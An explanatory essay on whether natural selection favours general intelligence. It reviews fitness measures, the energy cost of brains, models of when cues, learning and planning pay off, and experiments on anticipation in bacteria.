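# Does natural selection favour general intelligence? The evidence on prediction, foresight and technology

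## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Living things differ enormously in how much they can find out about the world and what they can do with that information. A bacterium can swim towards sugar, while people have gone from chipping stones to building power stations over a few million years. Evolutionary biologists have long disagreed about what this range implies. Some think that natural selection, given time, tends to produce open-ended intelligence of the human kind. Others think that it mostly produces narrower abilities that need fewer resources, and that human intelligence is an unlikely exception. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what words mean, especially "favours" and "intelligence".

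### Selection without a goal

Natural selection is a non-random difference in reproduction. Individuals in a population vary, and parents pass some of that variation to their offspring. Some heritable variants leave more offspring than others because of their effects on the organisms that carry them, so they make up a larger share of the next generation. Gregory (2009), in *Understanding Natural Selection*, splits the process into two steps that students often confuse. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce new variants regardless of their usefulness, and differences in survival and reproduction then sort them. Selection makes a variant more common only if it does better than the available alternatives now, even if it would help descendants a million years later. A population's adaptations are therefore adaptations to conditions its ancestors met.

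When biologists write that selection "favours" a trait, they mean that in a particular population and environment, carriers of the trait leave more descendants than carriers of the alternatives, once the trait's disadvantages are counted. A selection pressure is a feature of the environment that causes this difference, such as a hard winter or a new predator.

Whether selection favours an ability depends on whether its benefits outweigh the resources it uses. One species of Mexican fish has an eyed form and an eyeless form that lives in caves. Moran and colleagues (2015), in *The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish*, calculated that sight in the eyed form uses 15% of resting metabolism (the energy an animal burns while doing nothing) in a one-gram fish and 5% in an 8.5-gram fish. In a dark cave the same tissue would use as much energy and provide no benefit,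 so a heritable tendency to grow less of it could spread. It is less certain that saving energy drove the loss. According to the review *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life*, few studies have checked directly whether the caves are short of food, and one experienced observer of the fish doubted that they are. If saving energy did drive the loss, selection removed one of the most useful abilities in the animal kingdom from a lineage that already had it.

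All such comparisons use fitness, which is an organism's expected contribution of descendants to later generations. The contribution is "expected" because the actual number of descendants also depends on luck, and lightning may strike the fitter of two birds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fitness* treats fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that never breaks.

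Counting the next generation's offspring is not enough, as an example in the same entry makes clear. Organism *a* leaves two offspring every year. Organism *b* leaves one in odd years and three in even years. Both average two, but descendants multiply. Over two years *a*'s line grows by a factor of 2 × 2 = 4 and *b*'s by 1 × 3 = 3. If every parent breeds once and dies, ten years give 1,024 descendants against 243. (The entry prints 512 for the steady line, which is one doubling short.) Over many generations, then, fitness is the growth rate of a lineage. The philosophers Pence and Ramsey have a definition that captures this, which in slightly simplified notation reads

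$$F = \exp\left(\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{1}{t}\,E[\ln N(t)]\right)$$

Here N(t) is the number of descendants at time t, and E is the average over all the ways the lineage's history might go. For *a* the formula gives 2, for *b* the square root of 3, about 1.73. Because of the logarithm, a bad year pulls the figure down more than an equally good year lifts it. So an ability that raises the average yield but now and then ruins its owner can lose to a duller one that never does. (The formula has gaps. If a lineage's numbers fluctuate wildly enough, F may not settle on any value.)

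Fitness is also relative. A clever bird may raise more young than it needs to replace itself, but if its duller neighbours raise even more, cleverness becomes rarer. Sol, Bateman-Neubert and colleagues (2025) argue in *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* that even a useful mental ability can evolve only if it gives an advantage over other members of the same population.

### A ladder of abilities

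The word "intelligence" covers several abilities that may have quite different evolutionary causes. They can be roughly ordered by how far each one frees an animal from relying on what it senses at the moment.

1. *Sensing the surroundings.* An earthworm detects light and draws back into the soil. It reacts to what is there now.
2. *Anticipatory response.* A squirrel in its first autumn buries nuts, although it has never lived through a winter. The shortening days are a cue, meaning something the animal can detect now that carries information about a present or coming state of its surroundings. Ancestors that reacted to the cue left more descendants, and the young squirrel inherits the reaction without having to learn it.
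3. *Learned prediction.* A bee finds nectar in flowers of a certain colour and scent and afterwards heads for others like them. This is learning, a change in an individual's behaviour that its own experience has caused.
4. *Planning.* A cat on an unfamiliar wall would be planning if it chose its way down by working through where each ledge leads before it moved. A cat that takes yesterday's route because it worked yesterday is not planning.
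5. *Foresight.* Someone who is full from breakfast packs a lunch. Foresight means imagining a future situation and acting for it, including for needs not felt now. Humans do this all the time, and researchers dispute whether any other animal does.
6. *Technological expansion.* Over many generations the range and power of tools keep growing, with no evident ceiling, as when people went from stone blades to steel ones and on to machine tools. Only humans supply an example, and they have done it once.

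The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a similar scheme in the 1990s, the "Tower of Generate and Test", which Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes in *Towers and Trees*. At the bottom are Darwinian creatures, which adapt only through mutation and selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. Popperian creatures can test options internally, "offline", and reject bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures add social tools, especially language. The tower has no separate level for foresight, but there is a reason to add one, because an animal that can work out a route to food it craves now might still be unable to prepare for tomorrow's hunger.

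Learned prediction and planning are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Gulls that open crisp bags go through several steps in order, and they look as if they are planning to reach the crisps from the start. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, report a simpler explanation from Lind and Jon-And. If past meals have made the bag itself rewarding to the gull, each step can lead to the next by association, so the gull would need only learned prediction and would not have to represent the whole sequence.

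Leadbeater and Thornton would also object to the ladder if anyone read it as a ranking of species. An earthworm's lineage has been evolving for as long as a person's. They are uneasy, too, about treating associative learning as a primitive starting point, because networks of such "simple" processes provide much of the material for cognitive differences among animals. Both points are fair. The ladder ranks only abilities, and a higher ability may turn out to consist largely of lower ones combined in a new way.

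A lineage may also benefit from one rung without any pressure towards the next. The squirrel's hoarding works as long as the cue that triggers it reliably precedes winter. A squirrel that could imagine winter would bury much the same nuts, but would have to feed any extra brain tissue this required. If the climate shifts and the old cue misleads, a fixed response can do harm and learning may become an advantage. But the pressure to learn would then come from the change in climate rather than from hoarding.

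Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) argue in *Transitions in cognitive evolution* that selection for a more efficient or more robust nervous system can change how it computes, and that the changed system can then evolve kinds of cognition previously out of reach. On their account, a lineage could become able to reach a higher rung as a side effect of that selection.

### Three meanings of general intelligence

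General intelligence is ability that carries over to many kinds of problem, including new ones. Its opposite is ability specialised for a single task, such as an exceptional memory for hidden food in an animal that is unremarkable at everything else. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) describes the broad notion in animals as involving gaining new knowledge from the physical or social world, using it in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and solving novel problems. Three different things have this name or a similar one, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

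Psychologists have a statistic called g. If a few hundred people take a varied set of tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Factor analysis, a method for finding a few quantities that would account for many correlations, then yields a single factor, g, which in humans typically explains around 40% of the variation in scores. It summarises differences between individuals of one species. If every member of a species were equally brilliant, there would be no differences to summarise and no g to find. Nor does g establish that brains contain one all-purpose faculty. Burkart and colleagues describe a rival model in which separate abilities begin independently and help one another along during development, and it produces the same correlations. (Researchers have reported g in some rodents and primates too.)

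Species also differ from each other in ability. Sol and colleagues note that pigeons can master surprisingly complex tasks and seem to use mental processes similar to those of crows, but that they learn more slowly, need more trials and carry less over to other problems. This comparison between species doesn't show whether an individual pigeon that is good at one task is also good at others, which is what g would measure.

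The ability to build power stations belongs to societies. It depends on cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge that improves as people pass it on, until it goes beyond what any one person would invent alone. No one person knows everything needed to make a telephone from ore and oil. Crows could in principle become more intelligent for ten million years, and each generation might still make the same tools as its grandparents. An argument from g in mice, or from clever crows, to technological civilisation therefore needs a further premise.

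### What a brain costs, and the puzzle

An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20–25% of its energy at rest. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues (2022), in *The economics of brain size evolution in vertebrates*, attribute this high energy use to electrical signalling, especially the passing of signals between nerve cells. Other mammals' brains use a smaller share, whether measured at rest or over a whole day, though published figures disagree about how much smaller. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the brain's share of resting metabolism at 3–4% in most mammals and about 8% in monkeys and apes. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* puts its share of total daily energy use at 8% for mice and 13% for monkeys.

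The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in childhood. The subplate review reports that it uses about 87% of a newborn's resting energy and 44% of a five-year-old's, while *From fossils to mind* gives a figure above 60% for the period when connections between neurons form fastest. Energy used by the brain cannot also build the body, so large-brained animals tend to grow slowly and start breeding late. This delay is how the brain's energy use reduces fitness. The brain also needs a constant supply of energy, since even a temporary interruption can damage it.

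These figures are all for the whole brain, which also handles sight, balance and breathing, so they do not isolate the share used for general intelligence. They do show why a larger brain is not always an advantage. Heldstab and colleagues conclude that larger brains can evolve only in lineages where the benefits outweigh both the extra energy use and the slower development. They suggest that in fast-flying bats, these demands may even have made brains shrink.

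It is also doubtful that the benefits of general ability outweigh its drawbacks, and Burkart and colleagues call this a major evolutionary puzzle. A specialised mechanism is already tuned to a problem the species has faced for thousands of generations, and it works quickly and with little effort. General ability relies on slow learning, can reach wrong answers, and may need disproportionately more brain tissue. For example, a digger wasp that is interrupted while measuring the hole where it will put a larva and its food starts the whole routine again. If interruptions are rare, a wasp that could reason about where it had left off would only occasionally save a few minutes, but it would have to feed the extra tissue every day.

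Burkart and colleagues acknowledge that some biologists doubt the puzzle's premise that specialised mechanisms evolve more easily than general ones. General ability should also do better where conditions change unpredictably, because a ready-made answer is of little use once the problem has changed. The puzzle still undermines the assumption that smarter animals must be fitter. In *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, Madden and colleagues (2025) call that assumption intuitive but list several factors that weaken it: the resources that neural tissue requires, conflicts between mental abilities, and circumstances in which learning fast or remembering more brings no benefit. They expect to find that cognitive performance raises fitness in some animals and lowers it in others.

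Biologists have given two opposed accounts of how humans came to have general intelligence. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris has defended the view that intelligence is a likely outcome of evolution, because the problems it solves are common and separate lineages have repeatedly evolved parts of the solution. Stephen Jay Gould argued that it is a rare accident that depended on an improbable series of circumstances, and that it would most likely never appear if life's history started again.

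## Theory: when prediction and planning repay their cost

Conway Morris and Gould disagreed about outcomes over hundreds of millions of years. Selection acts on much smaller differences, between animals that use cues, learn or think ahead and neighbours that don't. Mathematical models can quantify those differences, but only for environments far simpler than real ones.

### What a cue is worth

In *The fitness value of information*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) work out how much fitness an organism could give up to know what is coming and still benefit. They consider organisms that live for one year and must commit early to one of two body forms. In an annual plant, for example, one form might suit wet summers and the other dry ones. A plant with the wrong form dies without seed. Each summer is wet with probability p, independently of other years, and every plant in the population gets the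 same summer. A plant with the right form leaves w₁ offspring in a wet year or w₂ in a dry one.

Suppose first that the seedlings get no cue about the coming summer. If wet years are common, a genotype that always grows the wet form has the best prospects for next year, but the first dry summer wipes it out. A genotype that produces a mixture of wet and dry forms does better in the long run. Biologists call this bet-hedging. Each seedling's form is random, so some of the parent's offspring survive whether the summer is wet or dry. Bacteria also hedge in this way when a few cells in a colony stay dormant and so survive an antibiotic that kills the rest.

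Let x be the share of seedlings that take the wet form. The lineage multiplies by w₁x in a wet year and by w₂(1 − x) in a dry one. As before, the average logarithm of growth decides the long run:

$$R(x) = p\ln(w_1 x) + (1-p)\ln\big(w_2(1-x)\big)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), so the best mixture is x = p, whatever the payoffs w₁ and w₂. If nine summers in ten are wet, nine seedlings in ten should take the wet form.

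Now give the seedlings a perfect cue, perhaps something in the spring soil that always differs between wet and dry years. All of them take the right form, and the average log growth rises to p ln w₁ + (1 − p) ln w₂. Subtracting the hedger's growth leaves the value of the cue:

$$G = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus signs, which would wrongly imply that knowledge is harmful. The payoffs cancel again, leaving the Shannon entropy of the environment, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when both kinds of year are equally likely and zero when one is certain. John Kelly had found the same relation for gamblers in 1956. A racetrack bettor who reinvests all winnings and gets a tip about the race is in the same position as the plant lineage, and the tip can raise the growth rate of the bettor's capital by at most the amount of information it carries.

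Suppose that detecting the cue reduces a plant's fitness by a fraction c every year. Plants with the detector still outgrow the hedgers as long as c is below 1 − e^(−G). With equal odds, hedgers lose half their seedlings every year, so the detector is worth having if c is below 50%. At odds of 90 to 10, a hedging line keeps nine-tenths of its seedlings in nine years out of ten and one-tenth in the other, a geometric mean of 72% a year. Even a perfect detector is then worth having only if c is below about 28%.

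Mistakes are rarely fatal. If a mismatched plant leaves half as many offspring as a matched one, an even mixture achieves three-quarters of full fitness every year, so with equal odds the value of perfect knowledge falls to 25% of full fitness. If nine years in ten are wet, hedging no longer helps. A plant without information then does best by always taking the wet form, even though it leaves half as many offspring in the one dry year in ten, and perfect knowledge is worth only about 7%.

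| Largest fitness cost worth paying for a perfect cue | Odds 50 to 50 | Odds 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form is fatal | 50% | 28% |
| Wrong form halves fitness | 25% | 7% |

Real cues can also be wrong. Suppose the odds are equal, mismatches are fatal and the cue is right 80% of the time. The plants still hedge, but now 80 to 20 in favour of the form the cue points to, and their yearly growth is 0.61 of the maximum instead of 0.50. They could give up about 18% of that growth to use the cue and still do as well as plants without it. The cue yields only 28% of the gain in log growth that a perfect cue would, although its accuracy is 60% of the way from a coin toss to certainty. The gain in log growth equals the mutual information between cue and environment, which is the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the year.

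The equality holds only where the organism would hedge both with and without the cue. Elsewhere, a cue can carry information and be worth nothing. One example is the 80% cue in the mild world, where nine years in ten are wet and a mistake halves fitness. When the cue indicates a dry year, a wet one is still 69% likely, because dry years are so rare that most warnings are false. The plant benefits from growing some dry forms only when the chance of a wet year is below two-thirds. It should therefore grow the wet form whatever it detects, and any tissue it uses for detection is wasted. If mistakes were fatal, the same cue would be worth about 7%.

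Bergstrom and Lachmann also prove that the gain from any cue can't exceed the entropy of the environment, whatever the fitness consequences of each response. This limit applies to intelligence as well as to the senses, because an animal can't remove more uncertainty than there is, however cleverly it combines its evidence. In a nearly constant environment there is little uncertainty to remove, so forecasting adds too little fitness to make up for a brain that uses a lot of energy. The limit is higher in a more varied environment. If ten conditions are equally likely and each needs a different form, only a tenth of uninformed organisms survive. A cue that rules out five of the conditions lets a fifth survive, which doubles fitness, and a perfect cue multiplies it by ten.

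These percentages apply to a single decision made once in a lifetime. An animal makes many decisions, so its total gain from better prediction could be much larger than any one entry in the table. The figures also assume that all individuals share the same luck. If each seedling landed in its own patch, with 90% of patches wet every year, a large family growing only the wet form would reliably keep 90% of its members. Perfect knowledge would then be worth 10%, even if mistakes were fatal, compared with 28% in the shared-weather model. Bergstrom and Lachmann consider only shared risks such as drought, and leave the mixture of shared and private risks for later work.

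*Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025) extends the mathematics to individuals that switch between forms during their lives. If the baseline is a population whose forms are unrelated to its surroundings, information and fitness are again equivalent measures, and both have an upper limit. When *Information theory and adaptation* (2010) appeared, nobody had shown that real bacteria reach the growth advantage the theory allows. *The Physics of Life* (2025) lists the laboratory test as still to be developed, probably in chemostats, vessels that keep microbes growing under controlled conditions.

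The calculation also applies to organisms without brains. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* enters a host's mouth, where it warms up, and later reaches the intestine, where oxygen is scarce. In an experiment that Deans (2021) describes in *Biological Prescience*, warming alone made the bacteria turn down genes for respiration with oxygen and turn up genes for respiration without it, while oxygen was still plentiful. Switching is slow, and bad timing can kill the cell. Deans concludes that anticipation is most useful where responses take a long time and the environment is uncertain, provided its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Such a response may require only a change in how one set of genes controls another. The model measures the value of the forecast, and selection will tend to favour whatever mechanism produces it with the least loss of fitness.

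### When learning beats a built-in response

The bacterium's reaction works because warmth has preceded low oxygen for many generations. Learning is useful for relations that do not last that long. In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens argued that its value depends on when the world changes relative to an animal's lifetime. Bergman and Feldman (1994) summarise the conclusion in *On the Evolution of Learning*: learning is advantageous where events change between generations but stay regular within one. If the best food is the same for parents and offspring, the offspring can be born with the right preference. If it changes from hour to hour, what an animal learned yesterday won't help it choose food today. Learning has the advantage in between, for instance when a different flower is best each spring and stays best all summer.

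Stephens and Aimee Dunlap later restated this as a comparison between two probabilities, an approach known as the flag model. Suppose an animal has two possible actions. Call the certainty of the fixed best action c, meaning the chance that the action which has usually been best is best this time. Call the reliability of experience r, the chance that what the animal has experienced points to the right action. An animal that always performs the usual action is right with probability c, and one that follows its experience is right with probability r. So if learning is free and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, selection favours it when

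$$r > c$$

If one action is best 90% of the time and learning from experience identifies the best action 80% of the time, selection should favour doing that action by instinct. If the same action is best only 60% of the time, selection should favour learning, unless learning itself reduces fitness too much. Suppose the instinctive action is best with probability c, learning identifies the best action with probability r, and a wrong action yields a fraction m of the fitness of the right one. Learning is then favoured when (r − c)(1 − m) > k, where k is the fitness lost to learning as a share of full fitness. With r = 0.8, c = 0.6 and m = 0.5, learning is favoured as long as k is below 10%.

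The two probabilities correspond to Stephens's original account, since change between generations lowers c and stability within a lifetime raises r. The word "change" causes trouble because more change from parent to offspring favours learning, whereas more change from day to day makes experience useless. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) point out in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment* that definitions of change differ markedly between models. Unlike most ideas in this field, the rule can be tested directly, and Dunlap-Lehtilä (2009) found in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* that c and r together determined whether fruit flies evolved to learn.

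Much of the cost k is lost time, an opportunity cost that Dunlap and Stephens (2016) single out in *Reliability, uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, simulated animals live for 500 time steps, learn about food during the first part of life and forage only during the second. Longer learning may lead to better choices, but it leaves less time to forage. Eliassen (2009) adds, in a study of foraging, that information has value only when it leads to behaviour that raises fitness. The false drought warnings were worthless to the plant for the same reason.

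Stephens's account applies once learners exist, but doesn't explain how a lineage first acquires the ability to learn. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) studied that problem with Avida, a system in which small self-copying computer programs mutate and compete. Their ancestral program could neither move nor learn. Its descendants had to follow trails of nutrients that contained cues to the next turn. Programs evolved reflexes when cues kept the same meaning over many generations. They evolved learning when a cue's meaning differed between generations but held steady for stretches of a single lifetime, as Stephens's argument predicts.

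The programs needed both kinds of regularity because learning evolved from earlier reflexes. Alongside learning, they evolved an internal way of registering outcomes as good or bad, which supplied the reinforcement. Even in worlds designed to reward learning, it was only one of several successful ways to follow a trail. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), who used the same system to study how earlier mutations prepare the way for later abilities, describe associative learning in Avida as rare but evolvable. Selection can therefore favour learning for a long time while a population lacks the parts needed to evolve it. However, people designed Avida's instructions, so the rarity of learning there can't be used to estimate its rarity in nature.

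### Complexity, and whether it favours general ability

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed a broader principle, the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with complexity in its environment. Godfrey-Smith defines complexity as variety, the number of different conditions that affect the organism. A pond whose temperature, predators and food supply all vary is more complex than one where they stay constant, but only for creatures that those changes affect.

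The entropy ceiling supports part of Godfrey-Smith's thesis, since prediction is useful only if the environment varies. It also shows that variation is not enough, because a highly variable environment may offer no usable cue, and experience may be too unreliable to follow. The best response is then to hedge, grow a thick shell or lie dormant until conditions improve. The thesis is about what cognition is for, so it can be true even if most lineages in complex environments never evolve much cognition.

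Dridi and Lehmann (2016), in *Environmental complexity favors the evolution of learning*, modelled one version of the idea and went beyond Stephens's result. They found that learning can evolve even when the world is the same for every generation, if it contains more kinds of challenge than an animal can store responses to. The model animal has m memory slots. Some hold built-in responses, which are always correct. The rest are for learning, and the animal forgets whatever it has not met again recently. The world contains N_s kinds of challenge, but the animal faces only one block of N_b kinds at a time, just as one feeding site has its own foods, rivals and predators. At each step, a freshly drawn block replaces the current one with probability γ.

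Suppose that every slot starts out built-in, and a mutant turns one of them over to learning. The mutant spreads if

$$\left(\frac{\gamma}{N_s}+\frac{1-\gamma}{N_b}\right)(N_s-m+1)(\pi_L-\pi_U) > \pi_C-\pi_U$$

The first bracket is the chance of meeting the same challenge twice in a row, the only case in which a single learning slot helps. The second is the number of challenges for which the mutant has no built-in response. The symbols π_C, π_L and π_U are the payoffs for a correct built-in response, a learned response and a guess. The right-hand side is therefore what the mutant loses by giving up one perfect instinct.

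Learning gains an advantage over instinct as the variety of challenges grows. Suppose there are 20 slots, payoffs of 10, 5.5 and 1, and blocks of ten challenges with a one-in-ten chance of replacement at each step. In a world of 40 challenges, the left side is 8.7 and the right side is 9, so instinct narrowly persists. With 400 challenges, the left side rises to about 155 and learning spreads. Even learning that barely improves on guessing, with a payoff of 1.1, spreads once there are 4,000 challenges. These results depend on the challenges coming in blocks. If any of the 400 could occur at any step, each would recur so rarely that the left side would fall to 4.3.

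This result arises because the model fixes the size of memory. Each learned response takes a slot that a built-in response could have used, although Dridi and Lehmann accept that an animal need not store the two in the same tissue. If genes could easily encode another hundred reactions, variety would favour learning less strongly. The model may also overstate the benefits of learning. Over a wide range of settings, the animal that does best has no built-in responses, and no such animal seems to exist. Dridi and Lehmann infer that something in nature stops learning from becoming as efficient as those settings assume.

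The animal in their model can learn about anything, which a fixed set of instincts does not allow. But it fills each slot with a separate association, so what it learns about a berry doesn't help it with a snake. The model therefore doesn't show that selection favours *general* ability, meaning ability that carries over to new problems. The flag model, if anything, suggests that selection favours a kind of specialisation. When smells are reliable guides and colours are not, it predicts an animal that learns readily about smells and poorly about colours, which Dunlap and Stephens call prepared learning.

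The plant model also does not show whether selection favours general intelligence over specialised abilities, because a dozen simple detectors, each tuned to one cue, would produce the same growth as one flexible mind that used the same cues equally well. For general ability to win, a model would need problems that share enough structure for the solution of one to help with another, and new problems that arise faster than selection can produce a specialised mechanism for each. The general mechanism would also have to use fewer resources than the specialised ones it replaced, by enough to make up for its slower and less accurate answers. None of these models includes that comparison. They give good reasons to expect sensing, anticipatory responses and learning in suitable conditions, but they do not help resolve Burkart and colleagues' puzzle about general intelligence.

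Dridi and Lehmann define complexity by the number of challenges that an animal meets and can tell apart, so the complexity of a habitat depends partly on the animal living in it. A species that ranges widely, lives long or has fine senses faces more kinds of situation than a sedentary, short-lived species with poor senses in the same habitat. Better eyesight could therefore give an animal more use for a brain that can plan.

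### Planning and the view from land

Vertebrates got a sudden improvement of that sort when they began to leave the water, around 380 million years ago. Their visual range grew about a hundredfold because light travels much further through air than through water. A fish that spots a predator may have about a second to react, which suits a reflex. Fish have a specialised nerve cell, the Mauthner cell, that triggers a very fast escape, and the circuit disappears from the vertebrate line after amphibians. An animal that sees the predator a hundred times further off has time to consider more than one way to escape.

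Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to test when planning helps prey. The prey started at a fixed point on a 15-by-15 grid and had to reach a safe square at least 14 moves away, moving north, south, east or west. The predator started at a random location and was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey. At each step, it chased the prey with 75% probability and otherwise moved at random.

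Some prey planned: before each move, they simulated possible sequences of their own moves and the predator's replies, then chose the move with the best prospects. If they lost sight of the predator, they kept a set of guesses about where it might be. Mugan and MacIver varied the depth of planning from one simulated state to 5,000. Even 5,000 states let the prey look only about six moves ahead, because four choices at each of six moves make 4,096 sequences.

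Other prey followed habits. Each chose from a stored set of routes that had led to safety before, favouring those with the best records, and followed the chosen route to the end whatever the predator did. Mugan and MacIver took the stored routes from the successful escapes of the deepest planners, so that both kinds of prey would start with equally good knowledge and any difference in survival would come from the ability to adjust along the way.

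In the first set of trials the grid was empty, like open water, and the prey could see between one and five squares ahead. Longer sight improved survival and increased the advantage of deep planners over shallow ones. However, prey that relied on habit did about as well as the deepest planners at every visual range, because the one good solution in open space is to keep to the edge, and prey that have memorised it don't need foresight.

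To simulate life on land, Mugan and MacIver generated 200 grids with ten levels of clutter and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. They measured clutter by the grid's entropy, which is zero for an empty grid and rises as more squares are blocked. Planning beat habit only when entropy was between 0.4 and 0.6. By their formula, that means roughly 8 to 15% of squares were blocked, which is still fairly open ground. Below that range the prey could rely on the edge route, and above it there were so few passages that successful escapes again looked alike. Within the range, the right move depended on what the predator had just done. Planning prey hid behind obstacles, moved back and forth to stay out of sight, and drew the predator one way before going the other, none of which was possible for prey following a memorised route.

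The benefit of planning depended on sight as well as cover. When Mugan and MacIver limited planners' vision to one, three or five squares in the grids with the most varied escape routes, the planners stopped hiding, and their survival dropped to about the level of habit-driven prey with unrestricted sight. Because the predator was so often out of view, the planners chose moves based on an average of all the places it might be.

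To connect the grids with real places, Mugan and MacIver used lacunarity, a measure of how unevenly gaps are spread across a landscape seen from above. Planning had a significant advantage over habit in grids that resembled land, but not in those that resembled open coastal water or coral reefs. Planners did best in a patchwork of open and closed areas, as in savanna. However, measured reefs and other cluttered underwater habitats scored between 0.12 and 0.49, and land habitats between 0.23 and 1.35, so some reefs are as patchy as some land. The simulation compared seeing a few squares with seeing across the arena, rather than testing the hundredfold difference in visual range that motivated it.

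Several assumptions favour the planners, who had a perfect map and knew exactly how the predator chose its moves. Real prey have to estimate both, and an error about the predator's next step spoils every later step that depends on it. The perfect map also helped the prey that acted on habit, because their habits came from planners who had used it, but only the planners used the model of the predator during the chase.

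The simulation also let the prey plan without using energy or losing time to the predator, which stood still while the prey worked through 5,000 states. For a real animal, the work of planning multiplies with each additional step ahead, while a habit takes the same effort however long the route is. Mugan and MacIver suggest that brain size and warm-bloodedness may limit which animals can sustain this work. But in their simulations, a hybrid prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas, and planned only when entering or crossing well-connected ones, survived about as often as one that always planned. An animal could therefore save much of the effort of planning, though it would still have to grow and maintain a brain capable of it.

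In Mugan and MacIver's simulations, only the prey could plan, because simulating two planners took too much computing. They call the choice of prey as the planner arbitrary and expect that a planning predator would use cover in similar ways. That seems plausible, but the size of the advantage from planning remains uncertain. If the predator could foresee the hiding places, planning might become more necessary for the prey, or useless.

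The weakest point is probably the habit-based strategy that planning was compared with. A habit in this simulation is a whole route fixed at the start, and few animals flee a predator so inflexibly. Prey with a simple reaction, such as keeping the nearest rock between themselves and the predator, would respond to its every move without imagining the future. Mugan and MacIver did not test such prey. Their result shows that flexible responses beat rigid ones in patchy terrain, but they would need to compare planning with a good set of reflexes to show that the flexibility has to come from planning.

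Real animals fit the pattern only roughly. Whales and dolphins live in water but detect objects at long range by echolocation. Groupers and moray eels hunt together, which is unusual for fish. Among invertebrates, the best evidence of planning comes from jumping spiders and cephalopods such as octopuses. Both see unusually well for invertebrates, but cephalopods have always lived in the sea. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver take this as a sign that birds and mammals overcame some further obstacle. They also doubt that planning began as a way to escape predators. Early mammals may have first used it to work out routes to fixed places, such as an insect nest found by smell, and then turned the routes into habits.

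### The predator's side

Pratt, Weihs and Farhadi (2022), in *The Introspective Agent*, reversed the roles and varied the predator. They are computer scientists who study simulated robots, and they argue in part that their field relies too much on better decision-making when better sensing or speed might help more. Their predator and prey were neural networks that trained against each other by trial and error in a round arena with three obstacles, so both could adapt. Each predator had one of five speeds, one of three visual ranges and one of three levels of what Pratt and colleagues call planning.

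At average speed, they counted how many prey each predator caught in 10,000 steps:

| Visual range | Low planning | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 42 | 38 | 40 |
| Medium | 50 | 60 | 74 |
| Long | 66 | 118 | 132 |

Planning doubled the catch of a long-sighted predator but made no difference to a short-sighted one. The benefit also depended on speed. Very slow predators gained little from planning because they could not catch the prey anyway, and very fast ones gained little because they could run it down without a plan. A lineage that evolved greater speed might therefore escape the pressure to plan.

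"Planning" here refers to the discount factor, a setting that determines how much future rewards count during training. At the high setting, a capture 50 steps away keeps about 60% of its value, and at the middle setting less than 3%. A predator trained at the high setting learns moves that are useful much later, but it need not imagine those later moments when it acts. It could have learned a very good set of reactions, the kind missing from Mugan and MacIver's comparison. The experiment supports the claim that long-range vision makes it useful to take distant consequences into account, but it doesn't establish that an animal must plan to do so.

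Unlike Mugan and MacIver, Pratt and colleagues deducted energy for each increase in a predator's vision or planning, then looked for the predator with the best net return. When vision used little energy, the best predator saw far and planned far ahead. When vision used a lot, as in murky water, the best predator had little of either ability, even though planning still used the same amount of energy. High planning still helped predators that were trained with long sight and then tested with short sight, a rough imitation of the whales' return to the sea. That fits the idea that an ability can remain useful after the conditions that favoured it have gone.

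Pratt and colleagues invented the penalties for eyes and brains. They set each one at zero, one or two times the standard deviation of the catches across all their designs, without measuring the resources that real eyes or brains use. Their result shows that some penalties favour a short-sighted, reactive predator and others favour a long-sighted one that takes the future into account, but it does not show which penalties real animals face.

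## Breeding experiments with microbes, flies and fish

Pratt and colleagues had to invent penalties for eyes and brains, but living populations face real ones. In experimental evolution, biologists keep organisms such as bacteria or flies for many generations in conditions where anticipating or learning should help, so selection acts on both the benefits and the drawbacks. In artificial selection, the experimenter measures a trait and lets only the highest or lowest scorers breed, even if they are worse off in other ways.

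### Bacteria that prepare for the next sugar

*E. coli* passes through its host's intestine in one direction, meeting lactose, the sugar in milk, near the beginning and maltose about three hours later, according to Roemhild and Schulenburg (2019), in *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis*. A cell needs particular proteins to use maltose, and if it starts making them only when the maltose arrives, its growth stalls while it makes them. *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms* (Mitchell, Romano and colleagues, 2009) found that the bacteria start early, because lactose switches on the genes for using lactose and also, to a modest degree, the genes for using maltose. Exposure to lactose improved the bacteria's fitness when they later met maltose.

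The link runs only one way, since maltose does not switch on the lactose genes. If the two systems were simply leaky, we would expect each sugar to switch on the other's genes. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* describes a similar asymmetry in yeast used in fermentation. Stresses typical of early fermentation make the cells resistant to later ones, but later stresses do not protect against early ones.

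A cell reads a gene when a protein called a transcription factor attaches to the DNA beside it. Sugars and poisons can activate particular transcription factors and so change which genes the cell reads. To anticipate a later signal, a cell only needs the factor activated by an earlier one to also act on the genes used to respond to the later one, directly or through other regulators. Mutations can create, strengthen or break such a link.

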